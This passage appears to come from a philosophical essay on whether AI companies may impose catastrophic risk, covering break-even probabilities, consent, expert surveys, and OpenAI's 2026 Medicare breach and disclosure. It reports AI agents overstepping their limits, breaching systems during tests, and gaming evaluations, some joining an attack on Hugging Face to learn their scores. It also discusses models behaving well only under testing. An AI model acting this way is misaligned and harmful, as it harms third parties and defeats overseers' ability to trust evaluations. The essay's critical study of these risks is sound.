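
As far as ignition goes, the test was right on the facts. Whether the risk was reasonable depends on how likely ignition seemed on the evidence, and on what the project would have lost by waiting for better calculations. Neither the outcome nor the call for further work settles this, since scientists nearly always want to do more. With all life on Earth at stake, even a slight doubt may have been too much.

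Häggström sees a similarity between the physicists' report and the one OpenAI published with GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI judged that the model was "probably not yet capable of" copying itself and gathering resources on its own, but added that it needed more research to understand these risks fully. It released the model, and again no catastrophe followed.

### The taxi driver's offer

Häggström asks his readers to imagine sitting in a taxi with their two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to rise. The driver offers to jump the gap. Any sane passenger would refuse, because the jump would save only five minutes and has a 1% chance of ending in a crash that kills everyone in the car.

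The offer is bad even if a crash is very unlikely. Suppose each person in the car has 40 years left to live and values five minutes saved as much as five extra minutes of life. The jump is then worth the risk only if the chance of a crash is below about 1 in 4 million.

Häggström wrote in August 2025, just before OpenAI released GPT-5, that Altman had even more reason to hold back than the taxi driver. Nobody knows how likely a new model is to cause a catastrophe, eight billion lives are at stake instead of four, and the driver, unlike Altman, asks his passengers for permission.

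The number of lives at risk matters less than it seems to, because AI could also benefit billions of people. If the possible gain and loss grow by the same factor, the break-even probability stays the same. The taxi comparison works only if AI offers each person something as trivial as five minutes.

Häggström also doubts that expected value can settle the matter when probabilities are very small. He wouldn't object if the driver suggested a manoeuvre with a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of a fatal crash. A 1 in a million chance of killing everyone is harder to judge. It amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which is a lot for a single product, but multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss leads towards Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a slight chance of an infinite reward should outweigh everything else.

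Counting future generations makes this worse. If 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future, a 1 in a million chance of extinction amounts to 10 billion expected deaths. On some larger estimates, even a 1 in 10³⁰ chance amounts to trillions. Anyone who took such sums literally could hardly justify crossing the street, since that might also start a chain of events that ends in disaster. Häggström therefore gives the 8,000 deaths serious weight without treating them as decisive, and prefers to base his argument on people alive now.

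These doubts about tiny probabilities don't help the companies much, because he thinks the current risk is well above 10%. He accepts that others will dispute this figure, but says that before releasing a model, developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small.

On the prospectivist view, nobody strictly bears a burden of proof, because what a company ought to do depends on what the evidence supports, whoever collects it. But a low break-even probability has much the same effect as a burden of proof. If only a risk below 1 in 1,000 is acceptable, a company needs evidence that supports more than 99.9% confidence that its model won't cause a catastrophe.

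Häggström doesn't think companies' safety tests can provide this. No set of tests covers every situation the model will meet, and a clever enough model might behave well only while people are testing it. Staff also have to run a model to test it, so some of the danger arises before release. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* (2026) reports Elon Musk's suggestion that research was unlikely to slow down, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. That would reduce the dangers of wide use, but not the danger of a model causing harm from inside the company.

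### The Faust parameter

Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept in exchange for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his own might be as high as 2%. Häggström uses the term more broadly, for the highest risk of human extinction that someone would accept from AI development.

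Aaronson's Faust parameter is a break-even probability, not an estimate of the actual risk, though some readers thought he meant that AI had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. He did estimate the risk in a follow-up post, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, giving a probability of about 2% that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, and a similar or higher probability that it would play a central part in saving humanity. He favoured going ahead "with extreme caution". He was working on safety at OpenAI at the time.

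His estimate was rough. In another post, *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson joked that he had taken the geometric mean of the 50% that his friends who worry about AI might consider sane and the 0.1% that his other friends might, which is about 2%. In a later post about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he wrote that its authors had seen further ahead than he had and that he ought to update his views.

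Suppose that a 2% risk of catastrophe is acceptable. Häggström warns against applying that threshold separately to each new model. If the risk is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably also acceptable for GPT-6, GPT-7 and every new model from OpenAI's competitors. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98ⁿ. This is 50.3% after 34 releases and 49.3% after 35, at which point a catastrophe is more likely than not. To keep the total risk from 35 releases to 2%, each release could carry a risk of no more than about 1 in 1,700.

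The risks may not be independent. The models may all be safe, or all be dangerous, for the same underlying reason. Each harmless release would then be some evidence that the next will be harmless too, and the total risk would be lower than if the risks were independent. But later models are more capable, so a good record with weak models may be little evidence that strong ones are safe.

A simpler reason not to apply the 2% figure to each release is that Aaronson offered to accept that risk in exchange for *all* the answers to humanity's greatest questions. A model that provides a few of them, or writes better software, justifies only a fraction of that risk. People can accept a series of gambles without contradiction only if each adds enough benefit to justify its own risk.

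### What success might be worth

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) expects enormous benefits from AI, which he says could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI can bring such cures sooner, delaying it means that people will die of diseases it would have cured.

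The philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his earlier warnings about AI, works out what this argument implies in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He thinks building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) is more like risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient than like playing Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within a few decades unless medicine changes dramatically.

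In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence. If it goes well, they stay as healthy as 20-year-olds and can expect to live another 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Building it increases life expectancy as long as the probability of disaster *x* satisfies

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which means that *x* must be below about 97%.

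This is the break-even formula from the three-drug case, (*G* − *S*) / (*G* + *L*), where *G* is the value of success, *S* is the value of the alternative, and *L* is any loss from a disaster in addition to the years of life that people now alive would lose. The result depends heavily on these values. The first two rows below use Bostrom's assumptions, and the others use illustrative values.

| Assumption | *G* | *S* | *L* | Break-even risk |
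|---|---|---|---|---|
| People live another 1,400 years instead of 40 | 1,400 | 40 | 0 | 97% |
| They live another 60 years instead of 40 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 33% |
| 1,400 years, but extinction also costs humanity its future | 1,400 | 40 | 10,000 | 12% |
| 60 years, with the same extra loss | 60 | 40 | 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 1,400 years, but waiting five years would cut the risk to 5% | 1,400 | 1,282 | 0 | 8% |

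The last row compares launching now with launching five years later, rather than with never launching. At current death rates, about 96% of people would survive the wait, so the value of waiting is roughly 5 + 0.96 × 0.95 × 1,400 = 1,282 years. Nobody should accept a risk of more than about 8% to launch now, even if success would bring everyone 1,400 years of life. A 97% risk is acceptable only if the alternative is never launching.

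Bostrom knows this, and most of his paper is about how long to wait. In most of his models, the best delay is a few years at most unless the risk starts very high and falls slowly. He expects safety research to advance fastest just after a fully capable system exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. He therefore often favours developing the technology quickly and pausing for months or a few years before using it widely. When he adds safety tests to the model, the best delay depends on the results. He points out that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to let the results change their decision.

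A rough calculation shows that a delay has to reduce the risk only slightly to save more lives than it loses. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or 0.8% of the world's population. Suppose that a successful launch would immediately prevent all these deaths, and that a disaster would kill everyone. If the risk today is 10%, a one-year delay has to reduce it to about 9.3% or less, and a two-year delay to about 8.6% or less.

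Amodei believes a delay would do more than this. He says slowing down made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about the dangers from the weak models of the time. Now he thinks an extra year or two could "greatly reduce" the risk that something goes seriously wrong. If he is right, and the risk is still as high as he said in 2023, the deaths during a delay are not a good reason to hurry.

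### Doubts about the benefits

Bostrom thinks AI systems that fall just short of human-level generality are unlikely to reduce death rates quickly, because most new treatments have to go through long clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. He expects a superintelligence to do much better, but patients would still need to get the treatments, and there is no evidence from lives anywhere near 1,400 years long.

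The benefits may also be available without the danger. Bostrom says more limited AI, or ordinary medical research, could produce therapies that slow ageing. People could then wait much longer for a safer superintelligence.

Even if long lives are possible, people may not value them as the simplest model assumes. Bostrom observes that few would toss a coin to decide whether to double their remaining lifespan or die at once. He adjusts some of his models for this and gets somewhat longer delays. Häggström thinks the problem is more serious. In his reply to Bostrom, *Full speed ahead!* (2026), he predicts that most people would reject even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in return for the chance to live to 1,000. He calls it paternalism to tell them they have misunderstood their own preferences.

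People who refuse may not believe the offer, and some might change their minds if they were dying. But Bostrom's figures are supposed to measure what is good for existing people, so it counts against the figures if most of those people would turn the gamble down.

His calculation also leaves out future generations. In an online introduction to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and says that any overall judgement would have to consider other factors. In a discussion of the paper, a critic feared that people would quote it in favour of speed even though it assumed away almost all the moral and practical problems. The reply was that a narrow view can still be part of a more plausible one. That is reasonable, but a company can't justify its decision with the narrow view alone.

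### If we don't, someone else will

A company that accepts all this may still say that it can't choose whether the world gets advanced AI, because less careful companies or authoritarian governments will carry on if it stops. Amodei gives this as a reason for building the technology in his essay, although he also says that building it too fast is reckless.

Later in the year, Amodei (2026) explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* how he thinks a careful company can make AI safer. It can publish safety techniques that other companies adopt, and it can attract talented people by acting responsibly, which pressures competitors to act responsibly too. He aims to make the overall risk lower than it would be if Anthropic didn't exist.

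Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 12% if a careful company stays out and 10% if it takes part. Taking part is the better choice, even though a 10% risk would be far too high if the alternative were a world without advanced AI. The reduction of two percentage points represents 160 million fewer expected deaths. But if the company's presence speeds up the race and raises the risk to 14%, the same reasoning implies that it should stay out.

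It is hard to tell which of these is true. Amodei admits that a leading company also accelerates the whole field. Häggström recounts that DeepMind's founders set out to build superintelligence for everyone's benefit, that OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and that the founders of Anthropic and xAI distrusted OpenAI. The founders of each new company may have had good reasons, but they also added a competitor to the race.

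Häggström accepts that fear of rivals, commercial pressure and confidence that they can handle the danger help to explain why companies keep developing AI. But he insists that this doesn't excuse them. He compares the companies to players who always defect in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if they cooperated. Two companies could each be right that the other won't stop, and together cause a disaster that neither wants.

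The argument also depends on the evidence about what rivals would do. Devor reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet ‘swarm’ threat* that Altman told employees in September 2026 that OpenAI was open to slowing down but that he worried competitors wouldn't coordinate. After Amodei called for a slowdown, Altman publicly agreed with him, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Now that the leaders of both companies have supported a slowdown, neither company can simply assume that the other would refuse, and each has at least a reason to find out.

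Governments may be harder to persuade. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold China back. Amodei says that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States. Häggström replies that China's leaders are probably no keener than America's to destroy the world.

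Under some moral theories, the argument from rivals would fail even if its predictions were correct. A hired killer can't justify a murder by pointing out that someone else would have taken the job. If it is wrong to expose people to a serious risk of death without their agreement, it may still be wrong when someone else would otherwise do it.

### Who agreed to the risk?

Häggström says that at first sight it seems immoral for Altman to risk Häggström's life without asking him. But informed consent is hard to extend from medicine to projects that affect everyone. A patient can refuse an operation, but if everyone affected by a large engineering project could veto it, hardly any such projects would go ahead, and humanity would have missed much of the progress that made it rich. If a majority can decide, people who voted against the project still bear the risk. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson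 argues that this shouldn't be called informed consent, because individuals can't opt out.

Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent instead. In 2025 he called for elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it. In *Full speed ahead!*, he says companies should at least have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence. He complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

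Aaronson had already questioned this kind of demand. Nobody gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to introduce the printing press, cars or the internet, he says, and now that people have AI, it isn't clear what right anyone would have to take it away. The comparison with the printing press is weak, because its inventors had no reason to think it might kill everyone, whereas the heads of AI companies have said that their products could. His better point is that a ban would also affect people who had never agreed to it, including patients waiting for a cure.

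Bostrom's comparison with surgery makes the lack of consent more troubling, because his patient weighs the risks and decides for himself. A surgeon who operated on a competent patient against his will would wrong him, even if the operation was his best chance of survival. Similarly, developing AI could have the highest expected value and still be wrong on the evidence, if people have a right not to face such a risk unless they accept it. AI companies know that they haven't asked for consent, so they lack the excuse of Bruno's flatmate Sam, who reads a diary because he has been fooled into thinking that he has permission.

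### How far Jill's case helps

Even when Jill is 90% sure that a risky drug would cure John, she should give him the safe one. Similarly, if the risk of catastrophe from AI is 10%, a release may have a 90% chance of turning out well, but this doesn't make it right on the evidence.

Other features of her case don't carry over so easily:

- Jill has a safe drug. A company that stops building AI leaves people exposed to disease, to other global dangers and to whatever its rivals build. Slowing down is closer to the safe drug than stopping is, but it has its own risks. Bostrom warns that a pause could push work towards less scrupulous developers or the military, or turn into a permanent ban.
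- John would enjoy the cure and John would suffer if it went wrong. With AI, the people who gain and the people who risk most are often different. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch than people who are young, healthy and comfortable. Those who build the technology may also get a disproportionate share of the profits and the glory.
- Everyone agrees that each risky drug has an even chance of killing John. Estimates of the risk from AI range from Aaronson's 2% to the 95% that some pessimists give.
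- Jill prescribes once. AI companies keep releasing new models, and what they learn from one can change the odds for the next.

Amodei objects to picturing AI development as a gamble with fixed odds, which he compares to rolling "grim cosmic dice". He says the risk depends on how carefully companies train and test their models, and on whether they are willing to hold them back. He is right that this makes how companies develop AI as important as whether they do. But some risk remains even after a company has done all it can, and it still has to decide whether that risk is acceptable before releasing a model. If a company can reduce the danger, it is also harder to justify going ahead before doing so.

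### What a sincere belief can show

Amodei says he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that his company would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Suppose he is sincere and also believes the benefits outweigh the risks.

That still doesn't settle whether the decision is right on the facts or on the evidence. A developer's opinion can be evidence for other people, since he knows a lot about his own models, but he may also have reasons to believe what suits him. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is ahead in the race, is preparing to sell shares to the public and speaks of a $30 trillion market. These interests don't show that Amodei is wrong or insincere, and his warnings about AI don't obviously help him to sell it, although some people think they do. But they are a reason to check his conclusions against evidence that doesn't come from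 him. Clifford's shipowner would also have kept his ship in port if he had believed that she was unsafe, so a promise to stop if the company's *beliefs* change protects the public only if those beliefs follow the evidence.

Sincerity may not be enough even under the belief-relative standard, where it counts most. Under Parfit's definition, only the agent's beliefs about the facts count. The belief that benefits outweigh risks is partly moral, because it involves a judgement about how large a risk one may impose on other people. A developer might think that his next model has a 20% chance of killing everyone and an 80% chance of ending disease, and sincerely consider this a fair gamble. If it would be wrong to take a gamble with those odds, he would act wrongly in the belief-relative sense too by going ahead. Only a subjectivist like Ross, who lets people's moral beliefs determine their duties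 as well, would have to say that the developer ought to go ahead.

A sincere developer may still be less to blame than a cynical one. But as Häggström says, ignorance of the danger can't excuse the heads of these companies, because they have talked about it in public for years. They could be blameless after a disaster only if they had good grounds for thinking the risk was worth taking.

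## Whose evidence settles a contested AI risk, 2023–2026

A company's leaders may think they have good grounds for releasing a model only because nobody told them about a failed test. Whether the release is right on the evidence then depends on whose evidence counts. The same question arose when Jill left John's file unopened. But a company is harder to judge than a doctor, because its evidence is spread among many people and the public sees very little of it.

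Suppose a company has to decide in July whether to release a new model, and the benefits justify a risk of catastrophe below 1 in 1,000. Its leaders have read a summary of the safety tests, which supports a risk estimate of 1 in 2,000. They don't know that the model broke into another organisation's computers during a test in June. The company's records mention this break-in, and taking it into account would raise the estimate to 1 in 200. A careful search of the records would uncover two more break-ins and raise it to 1 in 100. The company has published its summary, but outsiders can't check it, so the public has reason to put the risk higher than the leaders do, at 1 in 500. Independent experts who read the summary give estimates between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20.

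| Evidence that counts | Risk it supports | Releasing the model is | Moral view that supports using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the leaders have considered** | 1 in 2,000 | Right | Zimmerman's view since 2014 |
| **What staff know and the records contain** | 1 in 200 | Wrong | Zimmerman's view in 2008, if the company counts as one agent |
| **What a reasonable developer would have found out** | 1 in 100 | Wrong | Kiesewetter's view, and Mason's if a reasonable developer would have searched |
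| **What is public** | 1 in 500 | Wrong | Kolodny and MacFarlane's account of "ought", when a member of the public is judging |
| **What independent experts hold** | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20 | Disputed | Thomson's view in 2008, in part |

Some of these matches are loose. Kolodny and MacFarlane's account doesn't specify which assessor a regulator should listen to. Thomson's standard covers only knowable facts, so it would include the June break-in but not the experts' guesses. An objectivist would use none of the rows.

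More evidence can sometimes justify less caution. If a careful search had shown that the June break-in came from a fault in the test, which engineers had since fixed, a reasonable developer might have released the model even though the record alone was a reason not to.

Under the standard in the first row, an executive could make a risky release right by asking for a shorter summary of the evidence. This is a good reason not to judge companies by that standard, even if it may suit a doctor who has a minute to decide.

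The second row has a different problem because a company's evidence can be scattered among its employees. Suppose one tester sees the model contact an unfamiliar address, and a colleague would recognise the address as a government health service. Neither knows that anything has gone wrong. One person who knew both facts and still missed the problem would have overlooked something obvious. But a company with thousands of employees may need weeks to bring the facts together, and a line in a huge set of logs hardly meets Zimmerman's 2008 test of being "immediately available" to it. The second row also leaves out what the company would have learned from a test it should have run but didn't.

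The third row avoids both difficulties. It counts the stray record only if a reasonable company would have found it, and the missing test if a reasonable company would have run it. But people can argue about what was reasonable, especially after something has gone wrong.

### A breach in June and a decision in July

On 18 June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model gained access to non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. The company said the breach happened during an evaluation and that the model hadn't accessed personal health records.

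Suppose OpenAI had decided in July to release this model. Critics couldn't fairly say that its leaders had ignored the breach, because the leaders didn't know about it. Critics could say that the company had the evidence in its records, since it later found the breach by reviewing past activity. Whether it should have looked sooner depends on what reason it had to look, and that changed during July.

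That month, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a US technology company. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack, mostly to find out how the test would score them, according to the Czech site SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. OpenAI wrote in its report on the incident that it realised on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

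A critic of a decision made before 20 July has to show that a careful developer would already have been checking its agents' past activity. Knowing about the breach makes this easier to believe, just as Baron and Hershey's students thought worse of a doctor's decision when they knew that the patient had died. The critic therefore needs an argument that doesn't rely on the breach. A fairly good one is that anyone who lets an agent act on the internet can foresee that it may act where it has no permission, and so has some reason to check.

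The case is much stronger after 20 July, when OpenAI knew that its agents had attacked one organisation but didn't know whether they had attacked others. If it had released the model on 31 July without finding out, nobody could fairly hold the Medicare breach itself against it, unless a reasonable search would have uncovered the breach by then. But critics could object that it hadn't waited for a search that, like Jill's test, could have changed the decision.

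Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in November, reports that someone at OpenAI had noted the breach by 12 August. Any later decision would have had to take the breach into account. The new evidence may be a reason to reverse an earlier decision, but it doesn't make that decision wrong in retrospect. A company that leaves a model on the market after learning of a danger is making a new decision on new evidence.

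OpenAI told the Australians about the breach 84 days after it happened and at least 29 days after somebody in the company had noted it. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company said it had wanted to complete its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account. In October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry and said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

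OpenAI already knew in August that the Australians couldn't check their systems for a breach they hadn't heard about. So the delay was wrong on the evidence OpenAI had, even if it turns out to have done no harm.

Governments also struggle to pool their evidence. OpenAI's email went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. Staff read it on 11 September and told Australia's cyber security agency on 15 September. Information Age reports that the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. By the second row's standard, the Australian government knew about the breach more than a week before the prime minister did.

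Something similar may have happened at OpenAI. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met Altman in September and said Altman hadn't mentioned the breach. Either Altman knew and withheld something his hosts would have wanted to hear, or the head of the company was unaware of something his staff had known for weeks.

### How far experts disagree

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its fourth survey in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian site Portfolio, summarises the results. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 responses were usable. The median respondent put the chance of future AI causing human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10%, up from 5% in 2023. The mean was about 18%. Just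 over half gave at least 10%, and about a quarter gave at least 25%.

These figures are less precise than they look. The researchers answered in December 2024, long before the breaches of 2026. The researchers most likely to have private evidence work at the leading AI companies, and the survey team thinks the sample under-represents them because they now publish less at the venues it drew on.

Question wording also makes a large difference. The median researcher gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but gave an even chance that every occupation could be automated only by 2098. The survey team can't fully explain the gap. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that in the 2023 round, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

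For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people and got 111 replies, mostly from academics. Respondents' opinions fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that people could always switch off, and tended to think that others exaggerated the risk of catastrophe. The other group expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself, and was more worried.

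The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts such as "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying in operation. Only about a third of the sample had done more than hear of that concept.

Field suggests that better explanations would help. But people who worry about AI are also more likely to read about its dangers, so the survey can't show that reading made them worried. It included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from one fellowship programme in Cambridge. These researchers knew slightly less than other respondents about some standard machine learning topics, so neither group was better informed about everything.

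Some of the disagreement may come from professional habits. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) describes an AI safety event in October 2026 at which academics were more reluctant than people from industry to speculate about the future. It traces this to the "AI winters", periods when the field lost its reputation by promising too much. An academic and an engineer may therefore have the same evidence even if only the engineer gives a high figure.

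Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, tried to separate real disagreement from misunderstanding. They asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. In each round, the experts could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. The experts finally gave 18 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. The figure for dangerous AI capabilities was 21.5%. Even with practical precautions, five risks stayed above 10%.

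This sounds more alarming than the AI Impacts survey, but the experts answered a different question. Saeri and colleagues counted a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe. An expert could consistently think a financial disaster on that scale likely and extinction almost impossible. The International AI Safety Report, which they cite, similarly covers threats ranging from biased algorithms to a catastrophic loss of control. A company can therefore make little use of a single figure for "AI risk" unless the figure specifies the harm.

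Other experts refuse to give a figure. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that a Swedish newspaper asked 50 Nordic researchers about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Three mathematics professors at one university put it between 60% and 80%, some others thought it was low, and others said nobody knew enough to estimate it.

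Three colleagues may have influenced one another, and if so, their answers are weaker evidence than three independent estimates. Language models are an extreme case of this problem. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models the AI Impacts question. He says their answers probably reflect their training data, which includes published surveys of experts. A company would learn almost nothing new by adding these answers to the researchers' own.

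Experts who agree about the risk may still disagree about what to do. In the AI Impacts survey, 34% of researchers said they would be most optimistic if AI developed faster over the next five years, 34% if it developed more slowly and 29% if it kept its current pace. How much risk to accept is partly a moral question, and machine learning researchers have no special authority on it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that most of the national security specialists it surveyed thought the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe was already at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of global leadership in AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, supported the survey.

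### Should disagreement make a developer less confident?

Suppose the leaders in the invented case, who put the risk at 1 in 2,000, meet an outside specialist who has seen the same test results and puts it at 1 in 20. Philosophers disagree about what people should do when someone equally well informed and sensible reaches a different conclusion. Some think both should move towards each other's view. Others think whoever assessed the evidence correctly may keep their view.

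With a low break-even probability, the leaders need to move only slightly for the verdict to change. If they give their own estimate 99% of the weight and the specialist's 1%, the average is

0.99 × 0.05% + 0.01 × 5% ≈ 0.1%

This is almost exactly the highest risk they may accept, so giving the specialist any more weight would rule out the release. Optimists have much less influence. If the leaders had started at 5% and given 1% weight to an estimate of 0.05%, they would still have put the risk at about 4.95%.

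The result depends on how the leaders combine the figures. Aaronson took the geometric mean of his friends' estimates, which gives a single high figure less influence than an ordinary average does. With a weighted geometric mean, the specialist would need about 15% of the weight to change the verdict. But if the leaders think there is a 1% chance that the right figure is 5% and a 99% chance that it is 0.05%, an expected value calculation should use the ordinary average.

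It would be absurd if anyone could block a release just by naming a high number, so the specialist has to show why others should trust the 1% estimate. People normally do this with a record of good predictions, but nobody has a record of predicting human extinction. International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not unreasonable, but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it". If he is right that nobody knows how, the leaders' estimate of 1 in 2,000 is no better founded than his 10%.

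The best reason for leaders to rely on their own judgement is that they have evidence other people lack. Survey respondents haven't seen the model or its test results, and they were asked about AI in general. A company that replaced its own findings with the median answer would be discarding information. Leaders can't avoid using their own judgement anyway, since they have to decide which experts to trust.

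A company's private evidence can point to greater risk, but it helps only people who look at it. In July 2026, OpenAI's records showed a breach that outsiders didn't know about. An outsider who was more worried than the company's leaders would have been closer to what those records supported.

Competition also makes the most optimistic judgement the most likely to take effect. Suppose five companies could each release a similar model, and the evidence shows that the risk is slightly too high. If each company independently has a 1 in 4 chance of underestimating the risk enough to go ahead, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76%. The leaders of a company that is ahead of more cautious rivals should therefore ask whether it has better evidence or has simply underestimated the risk.

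The leaders' confidence is reasonable if they can say what they know that the critics don't, and if that information would persuade a fair-minded critic. Usually the best way to find out whether it would is to show it to someone.

Forecasters also disagree about how society will respond to danger. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster AI progress raises the risk, because governments and the public have less time to adapt. But some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of the world's population. The incidents of 2026 are an early and very mild test of that expectation. So far they have led to apologies, an inquiry and plans for legislation.

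### What staff believe and how companies rate themselves

Company staff often know things that leaders haven't considered. In July 2026, employees set out their views in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", two months before Amodei gave his essay a very similar title. When leaders read such a letter, its contents become part of the evidence they have considered. If they don't know why their staff are worried, they now have a reason to ask.

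Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. International Business Times Australia quotes his claim that executives choose their words "to sound sensible" in the press while expressing fear in private. This is one former employee's account of private conversations, but if it is right, the public has been judging these companies on worse evidence than their leaders have.

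*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects estimates from other staff. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts it at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Averaging these figures would make no sense because they cover different periods and rest on different assumptions.

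The non-profit Palisade Research has published interviews with 12 current and former employees, including Irving. SMARTmania reports that Palisade found them through its own contacts and admits that members of safety teams are over-represented. One interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, advises viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her.

The advice is good, but viewers can't tell from it which way to correct her opinion. An employee might play down the danger to protect the company, or exaggerate it because a product that could end the world would seem impressive. Neel Nanda, also of Google DeepMind, says he would leave if he didn't think his work reduced the risk. Someone in his position has a personal reason to believe both that the danger is serious and that he is helping.

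Companies that rate their own models have the same difficulty. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers thought one of its models had made them about four times as productive, and adds that there are reasons to think this estimate is too high. An exaggerated figure makes the model look more useful, but also more dangerous to anyone worried that AI will speed up its own development. So the public can't correct for the bias by assuming that companies always understate the danger.

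### Outside evaluators, safety cases and disclosure

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. In the invented case, an evaluator with access to the records could find the June break-in. If she could report only to the company's leaders, they would make a better-informed decision, but the public would learn nothing new. If she could publish her findings, outsiders could check the company's summary. An evaluator who saw only what the company chose to show her would add little to that summary.

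There is already some evidence that outsiders can find things out. The figures about the agents that attacked Hugging Face come from an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety. But they investigated after the attack and at OpenAI's invitation, and evaluators have good reason not to annoy a company that can send them away.

A company might object that the choice of evaluator will decide the result. The safety researchers in Field's survey strongly disagreed that people overstate the risk of catastrophe, while respondents from industry tended to agree. The objection is fair when one evaluator's overall estimate decides whether a model is released. It matters less when the evaluator reports facts, because both groups can agree that a model broke into a computer system in June.

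A safety case is a written argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI said in September that it would require safety cases before training continues. Applying the requirement to training is sensible, because the model that got into Medicare's systems did so before its release. Requiring a safety case also places on the company part of the burden of proof that Häggström wants developers to bear, and makes it harder for its leaders to claim later that they considered evidence they never saw.

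The value of a safety case depends a lot on who has to be convinced. Clifford's shipowner could have written a safety case for his ship, citing all her safe voyages, and then approved it himself. A case that an AI company both writes and judges covers only the dangers the company has thought of and the records it has searched. The case would be more useful if someone with no stake in the release had to look for what was missing.

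Evaluators and safety cases might not have helped Medicare in August, when OpenAI knew about the breach and the Australians didn't, but a duty to disclose would have. People who bear a risk can't protect themselves against it if only the company knows about it. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study thought AI developers and governing bodies had the most responsibility for dealing with AI's risks, while users and the public were the most vulnerable to them.

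Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches. He said the company now immediately notifies affected organisations and is reviewing its agents' tests as far back as November 2025. When Information Age published *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations what it had found. Prompt reports will sometimes be wrong or incomplete, but an agency can correct a false alarm much more easily than it can investigate a breach nobody has reported.

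Australia plans an AI safety law for 2027. If the law requires companies to report only the breaches they find, a company that never searches its records will have nothing to report. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because the attack on Hugging Face had given it a reason to look. A disclosure law would also need to require companies to search their records.
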